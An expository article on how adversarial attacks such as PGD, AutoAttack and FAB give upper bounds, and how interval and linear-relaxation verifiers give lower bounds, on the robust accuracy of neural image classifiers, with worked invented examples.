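# How far adversarial attacks misstate the robust accuracy of neural classifiers: attacks compared with incomplete and complete verification

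## Robust accuracy and the bounds on it

A neural classifier takes an input, such as a photograph, computes a score for each class, and returns the class with the highest score. Its clean accuracy is the share of a test set that it classifies correctly. Researchers have known since 2013 that a change to the pixels too small for a person to notice can make a good classifier return a wrong class. Robust accuracy, which accounts for such changes, is the share of test inputs that the classifier gets right both unmodified and under every small change the evaluator allows.

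Robust accuracy requires the classifier to be correct under every allowed change to an input, and there are usually too many changes to check one by one. A handwritten digit from MNIST, a standard small test set, has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. Even if each pixel can only go up or down by a fixed amount, a single digit has 2⁷⁸⁴ altered versions. Researchers therefore bound robust accuracy from above and below. An attack is a search for a change that makes the classifier wrong, and the share of inputs still classified correctly after the attack is the attack accuracy. A verifier is a program that tries to prove that no such change exists, and the share of inputs with a proof is the certified accuracy. How far either figure can be from the true robust accuracy depends on what the search or proof establishes.

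### The definitions

Take one test image x whose correct class is y. Its *perturbation set* S(x) holds every image within a distance ε of x that is also a valid image. The distance is usually one of a few norms: under the ℓ∞ norm it is the largest change to any single pixel, under the ℓ2 norm the ordinary Euclidean length of the whole change. Validity matters at the edges. With pixel values running from 0 to 1 and ε = 8/255 (about 0.031), a pixel at 0.98 can rise only to 1, not to 1.011. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, write this as an intersection:

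S(x) = { x′ : ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε } ∩ { valid inputs }

The *margin* at a point x′ is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class:

m(x′) = f_y(x′) − max_{j≠y} f_j(x′)

A positive margin means the classifier is right at x′, and a negative one means it is wrong. (A tie gives exactly zero. Authors differ on where to put ties, and the formulas below count them as errors.) An *adversarial example* for x is a member of S(x) that the classifier gets wrong. Write m\*(x) for the smallest margin anywhere in S(x). The input is robust if m\*(x) > 0, and over N test inputs

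robust accuracy = (number of inputs with m\*(x) > 0) / N

Since x is itself a member of S(x), an image that the classifier gets wrong without any perturbation counts as not robust. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, note that some papers instead call x′ adversarial whenever its predicted class differs from that of x, even if x was misclassified. Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, require a correct clean prediction. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, define "local robustness" as an unchanging prediction over the whole set, so a network that labels a cat "dog" at every point of S(x) satisfies the definition. The share of locally robust inputs can therefore overstate robust accuracy unless misclassified inputs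 are removed from the count of robust ones.

One more quantity drops ε altogether. The *minimum adversarial distortion* of x is the distance to the nearest valid input that the classifier gets wrong:

d\*(x) = min { ‖x′ − x‖ : x′ valid and m(x′) ≤ 0 }

An input x is robust at ε exactly when its minimum distortion d\*(x) is greater than ε, so the values of d\*(x) for a test set give the robust accuracy at every ε. Conversely, Tjeng and colleagues point out that a solver that can determine whether an input is robust at a fixed ε can find the minimum distortion by binary search.

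### What a search proves and what a proof proves

One misclassified image within the allowed perturbation set is enough to prove that a classifier is vulnerable at an input x. Anyone can check such an image by measuring its distance from x, confirming that its pixel values are legal, and running the classifier once. Robustness at x is a claim about every image in the set, so testing a finite number of images without finding a misclassification does not prove it unless those images happen to make up the whole set.

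Marro and Lombardi (2023) prove in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* that deciding whether an adversarial example exists within a given distance is NP-complete for networks built from ReLU units, which compute max(0, z). Checking a proposed example is quick, but no known method finds one quickly in the worst case. Proving that none exists is coNP-complete, which means that in general nobody knows of a short proof to check. These are worst-case results proved using specially built networks, and particular networks can be much easier.

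Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, state that an input is not robust if an attack succeeds and is robust if a verifier reports a proof. A failed attack or a failed proof does not by itself settle whether the input is robust. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) observes that after an attack fails, a stronger one might still find an adversarial example inside the same ε-ball. Li, Xie and Li (2020), in *SoK*, a survey of certification methods, explain that "not verified" can mean either that the input is not robust or that the method is too loose to prove that it is.

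A failed attack is evidence of robustness, and a long, varied, well-tuned search that finds no adversarial example should raise confidence further, but neither justifies counting the input as robust. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal" because the claim is that *no* attack works, including those that nobody has written yet.

Verifiers differ in whether they can decide every input. An *incomplete verifier* solves a simplified, pessimistic version of the problem and leaves some inputs undecided however long it runs. A *complete verifier*, given enough time, either proves the input robust or returns an adversarial example. Tjeng and colleagues note that under a time limit a complete verifier behaves like an incomplete one, except that a longer limit lets it decide more inputs.

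An attack returns a point in S(x), and the margin at that point is an upper bound on m\*(x), the smallest margin in the set. A verifier computes a provable lower bound on m\*(x). *Beta-CROWN* (2021), which introduced a widely used verification method, plots these two bounds against each other for 100 test images. Suppose the attack gets the margin down to 0.8 and the verifier's bound is −0.5. The image is undecided, because the attack has found no error and the verifier has not ruled one out. If the verifier's bound were 0.1, the image would be robust, and if the attack reached −0.1, it would not be.

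### The inequality and its conditions

Counting is all that remains. Let C be the set of test inputs that a verifier certifies, R the set that really is robust, and A the set that the classifier still gets right after an attack. A verifier is *sound* if it never certifies an input that has an adversarial example. With a sound verifier every member of C belongs to R. Every member of R belongs to A, because an attack that stays inside S(x) cannot break an input for which S(x) contains no error. So C ⊆ R ⊆ A, and dividing the sizes by N gives

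certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ attack accuracy

Maleki and Adibi (2026), in *Cascading Robustness Verification*, state the same interval, with the upper end written as one minus the attack's success rate. They call the lower end, the certified share, "empirical robust accuracy", but Mangal and colleagues use that phrase for the upper end, the share that survives the best available attack. The order of the two bounds reverses in papers that report error rates, so in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018) the verified error rate must be at least as large as the error rate under attack.

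Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, define adversarial risk as the average, over inputs, of the worst loss in each input's neighbourhood. Any one attack gives a downward-biased estimate of this risk, and they call the difference the model's "obscurity" to that attack. If the loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, obscurity equals attack accuracy minus robust accuracy.

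By the same set argument, results from different verifiers and attacks can be combined input by input. One proof from any sound verifier shows that an input is in R, and one valid adversarial example from any attack shows that it is not. In an MNIST test by Maleki and Adibi, the tighter of two verifiers certified only 22% of the inputs by itself, partly because it often failed to converge. Together the two certified 36%, and the upper bound on robust accuracy was 48%.

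The inequality holds for one fixed network, and it needs four further things to be true.

The lower and upper bounds must come from the same test inputs. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* compares its results with those of an earlier method tested on 1,000 images instead of the full 10,000. For a robust accuracy near 63%, a random sample of 1,000 has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, so a lower bound from one sample can exceed an upper bound from another.

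The attack and the proof should use the same perturbation set. The same paper moved one competitor's results to an appendix because a different normalization of the images had led to a different ε. The inequality still holds if the proof uses a larger ε than the attack in the same norm, because the sets are nested: a proof at ε = 0.3 also covers ε = 0.1, and an adversarial example at 0.1 is still one at 0.3. If the proof uses a smaller ε than the attack, the inequality can fail.

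An attack's example is valid only if its change to the input is one the defence claims to withstand. If a defence claims robustness to changes of ℓ2 length up to 1.5, Carlini and colleagues note that an example found under another norm may be interesting but does not break the claim. It counts only if its change also has ℓ2 length of at most 1.5.

The verifier must also be sound. Li and colleagues distinguish deterministic verifiers, which never certify a vulnerable input, from probabilistic ones, which may do so with a small probability such as 0.1%. Certified accuracy from a probabilistic verifier is a lower bound on robust accuracy only at the stated confidence.

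### A thousand images

In an invented example, a classifier correctly classifies 900 of 1,000 unperturbed test images. An attack finds adversarial examples for 250 of the 900. An incomplete verifier then certifies 560 of the remaining 650, and a complete verifier with a time limit works on the other 90.

| Outcome | Images | Lower bound so far | Upper bound so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong without perturbation | 100 | 0% | 90.0% |
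| Attack finds an adversarial example | 250 | 0% | 65.0% |
| Incomplete verifier certifies | 560 | 56.0% | 65.0% |
| Complete verifier certifies | 63 | 62.3% | 65.0% |
| Complete verifier finds an adversarial example | 12 | 62.3% | 63.8% |
| Complete verifier times out | 15 | 62.3% | 63.8% |

Robust accuracy therefore lies between 62.3% and 63.8%. The attack accuracy of 65.0% was too high by 1.2 to 2.7 points, because the attack missed adversarial examples for 12 to 27 images. The incomplete verifier's 56.0% was too low by 6.3 to 7.8 points. Wherever robust accuracy falls in that range, the two errors sum to 9.0 points, which correspond to the 90 images that the attack and the incomplete verifier left open between them. Only the complete verifier shows how to divide the 9.0 points. It settled 75 of the 90 images, of which 16% had adversarial examples. That rate may not hold for the other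 15, which are not a random draw from the 90 because they are the ones on which the solver ran out of time.

Attack success rate and attack accuracy have different denominators, which are easy to confuse in this kind of table. The attack broke 250 of the 900 images that the classifier initially got right, a success rate of 27.8%. Subtracting that rate from 100% gives 72.2%, the share of *initially correct* images that survived. Attack accuracy is measured over all 1,000 images, so the 100 clean errors also count as failures, and the result is 1 − 350/1,000 = 65.0%.

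Researchers follow the same order as the example. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) puts each image through a clean check, then AutoAttack (a standard bundle of attacks), then three incomplete verifiers from loosest to tightest, and then a complete verifier with a limit of 400 seconds. The faster steps come first so that the slower ones can skip any image already settled.

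Real intervals can be much wider than 1.5 points. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025) compares several verifiers on a network called CNN-B-Adv. They certify between 38.0% and 54.5% of the inputs, and the upper bound on robust accuracy is 65.0%. Even the best verifier leaves 10.5 points unresolved. Some of these inputs may have undiscovered adversarial examples and others may be robust but unproven, and the share of each can't be determined from the two percentages alone.

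### Which way an attack can be wrong

A correctly run attack can overestimate robust accuracy but cannot underestimate it, because every image it breaks really is vulnerable. Too few steps, a badly chosen step size or misleading gradients can make the attack miss vulnerable images, which are then counted as robust. *RobustBench* (2020), a public leaderboard for robust classifiers, lists overestimation caused by error-prone evaluation as a key difficulty in comparing them.

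An attack accuracy can still look too low. The attack's examples may fall outside the perturbation set, or the figure it disagrees with may come from other images, another ε, other weights or an unsound verifier. The check has to be made image by image, because comparing totals can miss these errors. In the example above, a certificate for one of the 250 broken images would contradict the attack's result, but the certified accuracy of 56.1% would still be below the attack accuracy of 65.0%.

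Sampling is the only ordinary source of error that can make an estimate of robust accuracy either too high or too low. Robust accuracy, as used here, is defined on a finite test set, and a thousand images may happen to be harder or easier than the inputs the classifier receives later. Certificates don't correct for this because, as Carlini and colleagues stress, a proof covers only the specific inputs it was run on.

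## Running an attack to get an upper bound

Each image that an attack breaks brings the upper bound closer to the true robust accuracy. To break an image, the attack must find a misclassified point in the perturbation set S(x), and random guesses rarely find one when the set has hundreds of dimensions. An evaluator who has the network's weights can do better by computing how the scores respond to a small change in each pixel. The usual attack of this kind is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) put forward in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* as the strongest attack that uses only local gradients.

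### PGD step by step

PGD needs a loss L, a number that rises as the classifier gets closer to an error. An attack on image x with an ℓ∞ perturbation set runs as follows.

1. Pick a random starting point x⁰ in S(x).
2. Compute the gradient of L at the current point xᵗ, which takes one pass forward through the network and one pass back.
3. Raise every pixel with a positive gradient by a step size α, and lower every pixel with a negative gradient by α.
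4. Project the result back into S(x) by clipping each pixel to within ε of its original value and to the legal range.
5. Run the classifier on the new point. If it is wrong there, keep the point as an adversarial example and stop.
6. Otherwise go back to step 2. When the allowed number of steps runs out, restart from another random point. After the last restart, count the image as a survivor.

Steps 2 to 4 fit in one formula, with Π for the projection:

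xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇L(xᵗ)) )

For example, with ε = 8/255 and α = 2/255 (about 0.008), a pixel whose original value is 0.98 may have reached 0.995. If its gradient is positive, step 3 moves it to 1.003 and step 4 clips it to 1.

The attack uses only the sign of the gradient because, under the ℓ∞ norm, each pixel can change by up to ε regardless of the others, and changing them all by the full ε raises the loss fastest. Under the ℓ2 norm, the attack steps along the gradient itself, scaled to a chosen length.

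The check in step 5 catches an adversarial example even if a later step moves the input back to a correctly classified point. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019) makes this check at every step of every restart. Many attack programs return only the last point of a run. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) point out in *AttackBench* that this point is not necessarily the best one.

### Number of steps and step size

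Mądry and colleagues attacked an MNIST network at ε = 0.3 with a step size of 0.01. The network classified 98.8% of the unperturbed test images correctly. Its attack accuracy depended on how long each run was and how many random starts they used:

| Steps per run | 1 start | 20 starts |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 93.2% | 90.4% |
| 100 | 91.8% | 89.3% |

All four figures are upper bounds on the same robust accuracy. Stopping at 40 steps and one start would have overstated it by at least 3.9 points. Longer runs may lower the bound partly because they let pixels move farther. Forty steps of 0.01 move a pixel by at most 0.4, but its allowed range can be 0.6 wide, so a pixel that starts at one end can't reach the other.

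A large step crosses the set quickly but can jump over a narrow region of errors, and a small step may not get far before the run ends. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, ran PGD with momentum for 1,000 steps at seven fixed step sizes between ε/100 and 2ε. They attacked robust networks for MNIST and for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes. At every fixed step size, the loss levelled off at a lower value than they reached by changing the step size during the run.

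Their version, Auto-PGD (APGD), starts with a step size of 2ε. In a run of 100 steps, it checks progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the last check left the step size unchanged and the best loss has not improved since. After halving, it continues from the best point found so far. The evaluator chooses only the number of steps.

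Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of steps to test whether it was high enough. If the attack then breaks more images, the original runs were too short. For ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, they expect gradient attacks to converge within 100 to 1,000 steps, though they cite a case that needed a million. The best stopping point also differs from image to image. Liang, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness*, let APGD run past its usual limit on 88 CIFAR-10 images and found that it often reached its best loss only after that limit. A higher loss lowers accuracy under attack only when it turns a correct answer into an error, so this result shows that searches were unfinished but not how many vulnerable images they missed.

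### A miss in one dimension

A search can also converge fully and still miss. Consider an invented classifier with a single input x, an original input of 0, a perturbation set [−1, 1] and the margin

m(x) = 1 + 0.5x − 8·ReLU(x − 0.8)

The margin is 1 at the original input and falls slowly to 0.5 at x = −1. In the other direction, it rises to 1.4 at x = 0.8 and then drops steeply, crossing zero near x = 0.987 and reaching −0.1 at x = 1. The input is therefore not robust, and its adversarial examples fill a strip about 0.013 wide at the right-hand end.

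Suppose PGD follows the slope of the margin downhill in small steps. If it starts below 0.8, it moves left and ends at x = −1 with a margin of 0.5, and if it starts above 0.8, it moves right and finds the error. Doubling the number of steps doesn't help, because a run that has reached −1 stays there. Liang and colleagues propose a solver that checks whether it has reached a stationary point, which no small allowed move improves, but x = −1 also passes that check.

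Only the starting point decides the outcome. A run that starts at the original input always misses. A uniform random start lies above 0.8 with probability 0.2/2 = 0.1, so a single start misses with probability 0.9. If each start succeeds with probability p, the chance that all n independent starts miss is

(1 − p)ⁿ

Ten starts all miss with probability 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35, and an evaluator needs 44 starts to bring that probability below 1%. The gradient still helps a great deal, because without descent a random point would have to land in the narrow strip itself, and the evaluator would need 689 points to get below 1%.

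Restarts are much less effective when several coordinates must start in the right place. A ReLU network can compute the smallest of k inputs, each between −1 and 1. If that minimum replaces x in the formula, descent finds the error only when all k inputs start above 0.8, so p falls from 0.1 to 0.1ᵏ. To get the chance of a miss below 1%, an evaluator needs 459 starts with two inputs, 4,603 with three, and about 4.6 million with six.

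An attack on a real image can have a better chance than this, even though the image has far more coordinates. A network may have many adversarial examples near an image, and the starting values of most pixels may not affect where the search ends. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. They found that the final losses for each image were close together, with no extreme outliers, and conjectured that other gradient attacks would not find much better points. They acknowledged that isolated points with much higher loss could still exist. If one start in a million led to such a point, 100,000 starts would miss it about 90% of the time.

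The value of p varies from image to image, which can make attack accuracy level off too early. Suppose an attack faces 100 vulnerable images, 60 with p = 0.1 and 40 with p = 0.0001. On average, it misses about 40 of them after 50 starts and still about 40 after 100. The curve looks flat because the attack has already succeeded on nearly all the easy images and almost none of the hard ones. In *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022), accuracy under PGD levelled off over 1,000 restarts, but a more varied set of attacks gave a lower accuracy.

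Restarts can find adversarial examples that longer runs miss. *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) reports that increasing the attack to 100 steps lowered a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy under attack only from 57.4% to 57.2%. An outside evaluator then used 100 steps with 1,000 restarts and got 52.9%. That evaluation used a subset of 1,000 images, which gives a standard error of about 1.6 points, so sampling could explain part of the drop.

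Carlini and colleagues report that at least ten random starts have proved effective. Ten is a reasonable minimum for PGD, but the right number depends on p, which the evaluator does not know.

### The loss and the target class

PGD usually maximises the cross-entropy loss, −log p_y, where p_y is the probability that the network gives the correct class. Its gradient is

∇CE = −(1 − p_y)∇f_y + Σ_{i≠y} p_i ∇f_i

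When the network is very confident, p_y is close to 1 and every other p_i is close to 0, so all the terms shrink. A signed step ignores the size of the gradient, but once rounding turns an entry into exactly zero, the attack has no direction in which to move that pixel. Multiplying all the scores by a large constant can cause this without changing any decision. Croce and Hein studied a CIFAR-10 network on which nearly all the gradient entries vanished in this way, and dividing its scores by a constant made PGD effective again. The network's clean accuracy was 81.30%. Its attack accuracy was 79.67% under APGD with cross-entropy and 41.16% under APGD with another loss. This is an example of gradient masking, in which a network's gradients do not lead an attack to adversarial examples that exist.

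An evaluator can instead maximise the negative of the margin, −m(x′), which is positive exactly when the classifier is wrong. Its gradient is the difference between the gradients of two scores, and it doesn't fade as the probability approaches 1. Extreme rescaling of the scores can still cause numerical trouble, so Croce and Hein divide −m(x′) by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. Multiplying every score by the same positive constant then leaves the loss unchanged. They call it the difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss, where "logits" means the scores.

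Over 43 networks trained for ℓ∞ robustness, APGD gave an average attack accuracy of 54.00% with cross-entropy, 49.46% with the margin loss and 48.53% with DLR. The strongest fixed-step PGD tested gave 54.84%, 50.42% and 50.47% with the same losses. On average, replacing cross-entropy lowered the upper bound more than adopting APGD's step-size rule. On a single network, though, cross-entropy can give the lower accuracy. Mądry and colleagues got 93.2% with cross-entropy on their MNIST network and 94.0% with a margin loss, using 40 steps and one start for both.

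An *untargeted* attack succeeds if the classifier returns any wrong class, while a *targeted* attack succeeds only if it returns a chosen wrong class. Any targeted success is also an untargeted one, so the untargeted problem is never harder in principle. In practice, a margin loss steers the search towards whichever wrong class currently has the highest score, and the error may lie towards another class. Running one targeted attack for each wrong class covers directions that the untargeted attack may never search.

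Croce and Hein compared untargeted attacks, run with five random restarts, with targeted attacks on the nine highest-scoring wrong classes. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the targeted form of APGD with DLR gave the lower attack accuracy on 35 of 36 networks. On one of them, it lowered the attack accuracy from 48.41% to 35.93%. The untargeted form gave the lower attack accuracy on most of the MNIST networks, so a careful evaluator tries both.

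### Attacks that look for the nearest error

PGD searches S(x) for an error at one fixed ε. Other attacks search for the error nearest to x and return the distance to the closest one they find, which is an upper bound on the minimum adversarial distortion d\*(x). These distances give an attack accuracy at every ε. If the attack finds errors at distances 0.01, 0.02, 0.05 and 0.09 for four images, two of the four survive at ε = 0.03 and one at ε = 0.06. With PGD, an evaluator would have to run a new attack at each ε or search over ε separately for each image.

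The attack that Carlini and Wagner introduced in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) turns the two aims, a small change and a wrong answer, into one sum. For a target class t and the ℓ2 norm, it minimises

‖x′ − x‖² + c · max( max_{i≠t} f_i(x′) − f_t(x′), −κ )

The first term keeps x′ near the original. The second falls as the score for class t rises relative to the others, and κ sets the margin by which t should lead (Carlini and Wagner use 0). Writing each pixel as (tanh(w) + 1)/2 and searching over w keeps it between 0 and 1 without clipping. If the constant c is too small, the search stays close to x and may never find a misclassified input, while a large c can move it further from x than necessary. *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) describes a binary search over c, with a full optimisation for each value. This makes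 the attack powerful but often much slower than others.

DeepFool is faster. It treats the network as linear around the current point, computes where the nearest boundary between two classes would lie, moves there, and repeats until the class changes. For a wrong class l, the estimated distance to the boundary is the gap between the scores of l and the correct class, divided by the size of the difference between their gradients. In the one-dimensional example, the margin at 0 is 1 and its slope is 0.5, so DeepFool estimates that the boundary is at x = −2. If the classifier accepts inputs that far out, there is a boundary there, and DeepFool reports a distance of 2, although the nearest error is 0.987 away.

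DeepFool makes little use of the original image after its first step. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (Croce and Hein, 2020) addresses this with an attack called FAB. At each step, FAB projects both the current point and the original image onto the estimated boundary, then moves to a weighted average of the two projections, overshooting slightly to help it cross the boundary. Whenever it finds a misclassified point, it moves a tenth of the way back towards the original image and continues from there. A short final search along the line to the original image reduces the distance further. FAB has no step size to tune, and multiplying the network's scores by a positive constant doesn't affect its result.

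All these attacks can overestimate the distance to the nearest adversarial example. Croce and Hein (2018), in *A randomized gradient-free attack on ReLU networks*, computed the exact minimum distances for two small MNIST networks. Even the Carlini-Wagner attack's distances were on average 3% too long for one network and 7% for the other. An attack can therefore fail on a vulnerable image whose true distance is just below ε.

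### AutoAttack

Because each attack fails in its own way, Croce and Hein combined four of them with fixed settings into AutoAttack:

- APGD with cross-entropy, untargeted, in one run of 100 steps.
- APGD with the targeted DLR loss, in a run of 100 steps towards each of nine wrong classes.
- Targeted FAB, again with 100 steps towards each of nine classes.
- Square Attack, which changes the image at random and uses only the scores that come back, with 5,000 queries and no gradients.

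An image survives AutoAttack only if it survives all four component attacks, because one valid adversarial example proves that the classifier is not robust on that image. Attack accuracy should therefore be calculated by taking the worst result for each image, then averaging over images. Reporting the lowest accuracy under any single attack gives an equal or higher figure, since different attacks may break different images.

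On one CIFAR-10 network with a clean accuracy of 79.28%, FAB broke no images, so an evaluator who used only FAB would have reported a robust accuracy of 79.28% as well. Accuracy fell to 39.99% under APGD with cross-entropy, 32.34% under APGD with targeted DLR, and 20.44% under Square Attack. It was 18.50% under all the attacks combined, so the weaker APGD attacks still broke some images that Square Attack had missed, about 2% of the test set.

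Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test and do not claim that it is the strongest possible attack. When they applied it to published defences, it usually gave lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) tries to improve on AutoAttack by searching automatically for a good combination of attacks instead of choosing it by hand. In *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, adding another targeted attack lowered AutoAttack's result by only 0.01 to 0.02 points. The paper cites this small drop as evidence that AutoAttack is reliable, but the evidence is weaker than it seems because a second attack that follows similar gradients may miss the same images.

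### Choosing and running attacks today

*AttackBench* compares attacks under equal conditions. Cinà and colleagues tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks on nine CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, and allowed each attack 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. For every image, they recorded the shortest distance at which any attack had found an error. They then plotted each network's accuracy under attack against ε, and scored each attack by how closely its curve matched the curve from those shortest distances. For example, suppose a network's accuracy starts at 90% and the combined attacks bring it to zero at ε = 10. An attack that finds no errors has an area of 9 under its curve. If the combined attacks have an area of 3 and the attack under test has 4, its score is (9 − 4)/(9 − 3), or 83%.

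Under the ℓ∞ norm, targeted APGD had the highest average scores on both datasets, 97.6% on CIFAR-10 and 99.2% on ImageNet. No attack reached 100% under any norm, so Cinà and colleagues recommended combining attacks. These scores average over all values of ε, so 97.6% does not mean that the attack misses 2.4% of vulnerable images at a particular ε. The scores are also measured only against the best result of the tested attacks, which may all have missed a misclassified input closer to the original image.

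Implementations of the same attack can differ more than the leading attacks do. For ℓ1 perturbations on CIFAR-10, APGD scored 90.9% in its original code and about 26% in the ART library. The ART version made five random starts by default instead of one and reached its limit on passes before trying smaller values of ε. Restarts help only when the evaluator allows extra passes for them, beyond those needed for adequate runs. On ImageNet under the ℓ∞ norm, the original APGD code scored 39.1% and another library's version scored 97%. Cinà and colleagues noticed that the two used different default losses. An evaluator who reports only that they ran APGD therefore omits choices that can determine the result.

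Nearly all of the highest-scoring attacks make the step size independent of the gradient's magnitude, and none of the top-ranked ones keeps the step size fixed. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) says that running several similar variants of PGD is unlikely to reveal much, and recommends attacks with substantially different strategies. Carlini and colleagues also ask evaluators to adapt the attack to the defence, because default settings come from tests on older defences and may fail on a new one.

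Recent evaluations still vary in thoroughness. The 2026 adversarial-distillation work described above runs all of AutoAttack, whereas *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reran PGD with three random starts per image to check its comparison of two network designs. The extra starts raised the attack success rates but left the comparison unchanged. This supports the ranking more than the rates, since three starts can still miss an error, as they do 73% of the time in the one-dimensional example.

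## Getting a lower bound from an incomplete verifier

A verifier certifies an image, which then counts toward the lower bound on robust accuracy, by proving that the margin is positive at every point of the perturbation set S(x). Finding the smallest margin exactly is hard because each ReLU can switch on or off within the set, and each combination gives a different formula for the scores. An incomplete verifier instead uses a *relaxation*, a simpler set of constraints that allows every output the network can produce on S(x) and possibly others, so the smallest margin it allows is never higher than the true one. The image is certified if this value is positive but stays undecided if it is negative, because the negative margin may come from an output that the network never produces.

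An invented network with one input shows both standard relaxations at work. The original input is 0, the perturbation set is [−1, 1], and the margin is

m(x) = 0.2 + ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) − 0.6·ReLU(x − 0.1)

The first two ReLUs add up to |x|. The margin falls from 1.2 at x = −1 to 0.2 at x = 0, then rises to 0.66 at x = 1. Its minimum is 0.2, so the input is robust.

### Interval bound propagation

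The cheapest verifier keeps a lowest and a highest possible value for every number in the network, starting with the pixels. At ε = 8/255, a pixel of 0.98 gets the interval [0.949, 1]. Suppose the intervals entering a linear layer have midpoints μ and half-widths r, and the layer has weights W and biases b. The intervals leaving it have

midpoints Wμ + b and half-widths |W|r

where |W| holds the absolute values of the weights. At a ReLU, the verifier applies max(0, z) to both ends of the interval. The whole calculation costs about as much as running the network twice, according to *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*.

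In the example, the first two ReLUs have outputs in [0, 1] and the third has outputs in [0, 0.9]. The lowest margin these intervals allow has the first two at 0 and the third at 0.9:

0.2 + 0 + 0 − 0.6 × 0.9 = −0.34

No value of x gives those three outputs. The third ReLU reaches 0.9 only at x = 1, where the first one outputs 1, not 0. The verifier has lost the information that all three ReLUs take the same x as input, so it fails to certify a robust input.

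The same loss can occur at the end of the calculation, where it is easy to avoid. Suppose the correct class scores h and a rival scores h − 1, with h between 0 and 10. Bounding the two scores separately allows a correct score of 0 alongside a rival score of 9, so the lower bound on the margin is −9. Subtracting the formulas before bounding them gives a margin of exactly 1. The interval paper combines the last layer with the margin calculation for this reason.

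### Linear relaxation of a ReLU

A tighter relaxation keeps the connection between each ReLU's input and its output. Let z be the input to one ReLU, and suppose the verifier already knows that z lies between l and u. If l is at least 0, the output is z, and if u is at most 0, the output is 0. Neither case needs any approximation. If l is negative and u positive, the ReLU is *unstable*, and the verifier replaces its bent graph with a triangle:

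max(0, z) ≤ output ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

The upper edge is the line from (l, 0) to (u, u). The triangle is the smallest convex region that contains the graph, and its overestimate is largest at z = 0, where the line has height −ul/(u − l).

To minimise the margin in the example, the first two ReLUs take the lowest outputs the triangles allow, which again add up to |x|. The third has a minus sign in front of it, so it takes the highest. Its input z = x − 0.1 runs from l = −1.1 to u = 0.9, so the upper line is 0.9(x + 1)/2, or 0.45(x + 1). The relaxed margin is

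0.2 + |x| − 0.6 × 0.45(x + 1) = −0.07 + |x| − 0.27x

and its minimum is −0.07, at x = 0.

| Method | ReLU(x) | ReLU(−x) | ReLU(x − 0.1) | Smallest margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Linear relaxation | 0 | 0 | 0.45 | −0.07 |
| Intervals | 0 | 0 | 0.90 | −0.34 |

The relaxation also fails to certify the input, though by less. All of its error comes from the third ReLU, which outputs 0 at x = 0 where the line allows 0.45. (Complete verifiers remove the error by splitting the range of x into cases.)

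On a real network, this calculation is a linear program, which minimises a linear expression subject to linear inequalities. It has variables for every neuron, and each wrong class needs a separate program, so solving them all is slow. *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope* (Wong and Kolter, 2018) avoids this by using the dual problem, in which any permitted solution, even a poor one, gives a valid lower bound on the original minimum. The solution it uses takes one backward pass through a slightly modified copy of the network. The verifier also needs l and u for each ReLU, which it gets by applying the same method layer by layer. A loose range in an early layer widens the triangles in every later one.

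Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) show in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* that this shortcut amounts to replacing the triangle's bent lower edge with a single line αz, where α can be anything from 0 to 1. Wong and Kolter fix α at u/(u − l), which is 0.5 for the first two ReLUs of the example. The lower lines of these two ReLUs then cancel, and the bound drops to −0.34, no better than with intervals. Slopes of 0.635 and 0.365 would bring it back to −0.07. Every choice of slopes in this range is sound, so a verifier can look for good ones without risking a false certificate. CROWN, a widely used method on which Beta-CROWN builds, chooses the slope separately for each neuron.

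### How loose the bounds have been

A larger perturbation set makes the bound looser because wider ranges enlarge the triangles and leave more ReLUs unstable. If the example's set is [−ε, ε], interval bounds certify the input up to ε ≈ 0.43 and the linear relaxation certifies it up to ε ≈ 0.77, although the true margin is positive at every ε.

Tjeng and colleagues measured the same kind of shortfall on small MNIST networks not trained for verification. For 100 test digits, they computed the exact distance to the nearest image that the network assigns to a chosen wrong class, and compared the average with the distances that several incomplete verifiers could certify. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the best certified distance was less than half the true one, so a network that is robust at ε = 0.1 would be certified only up to about 0.05. The gap grew with the depth of the network.

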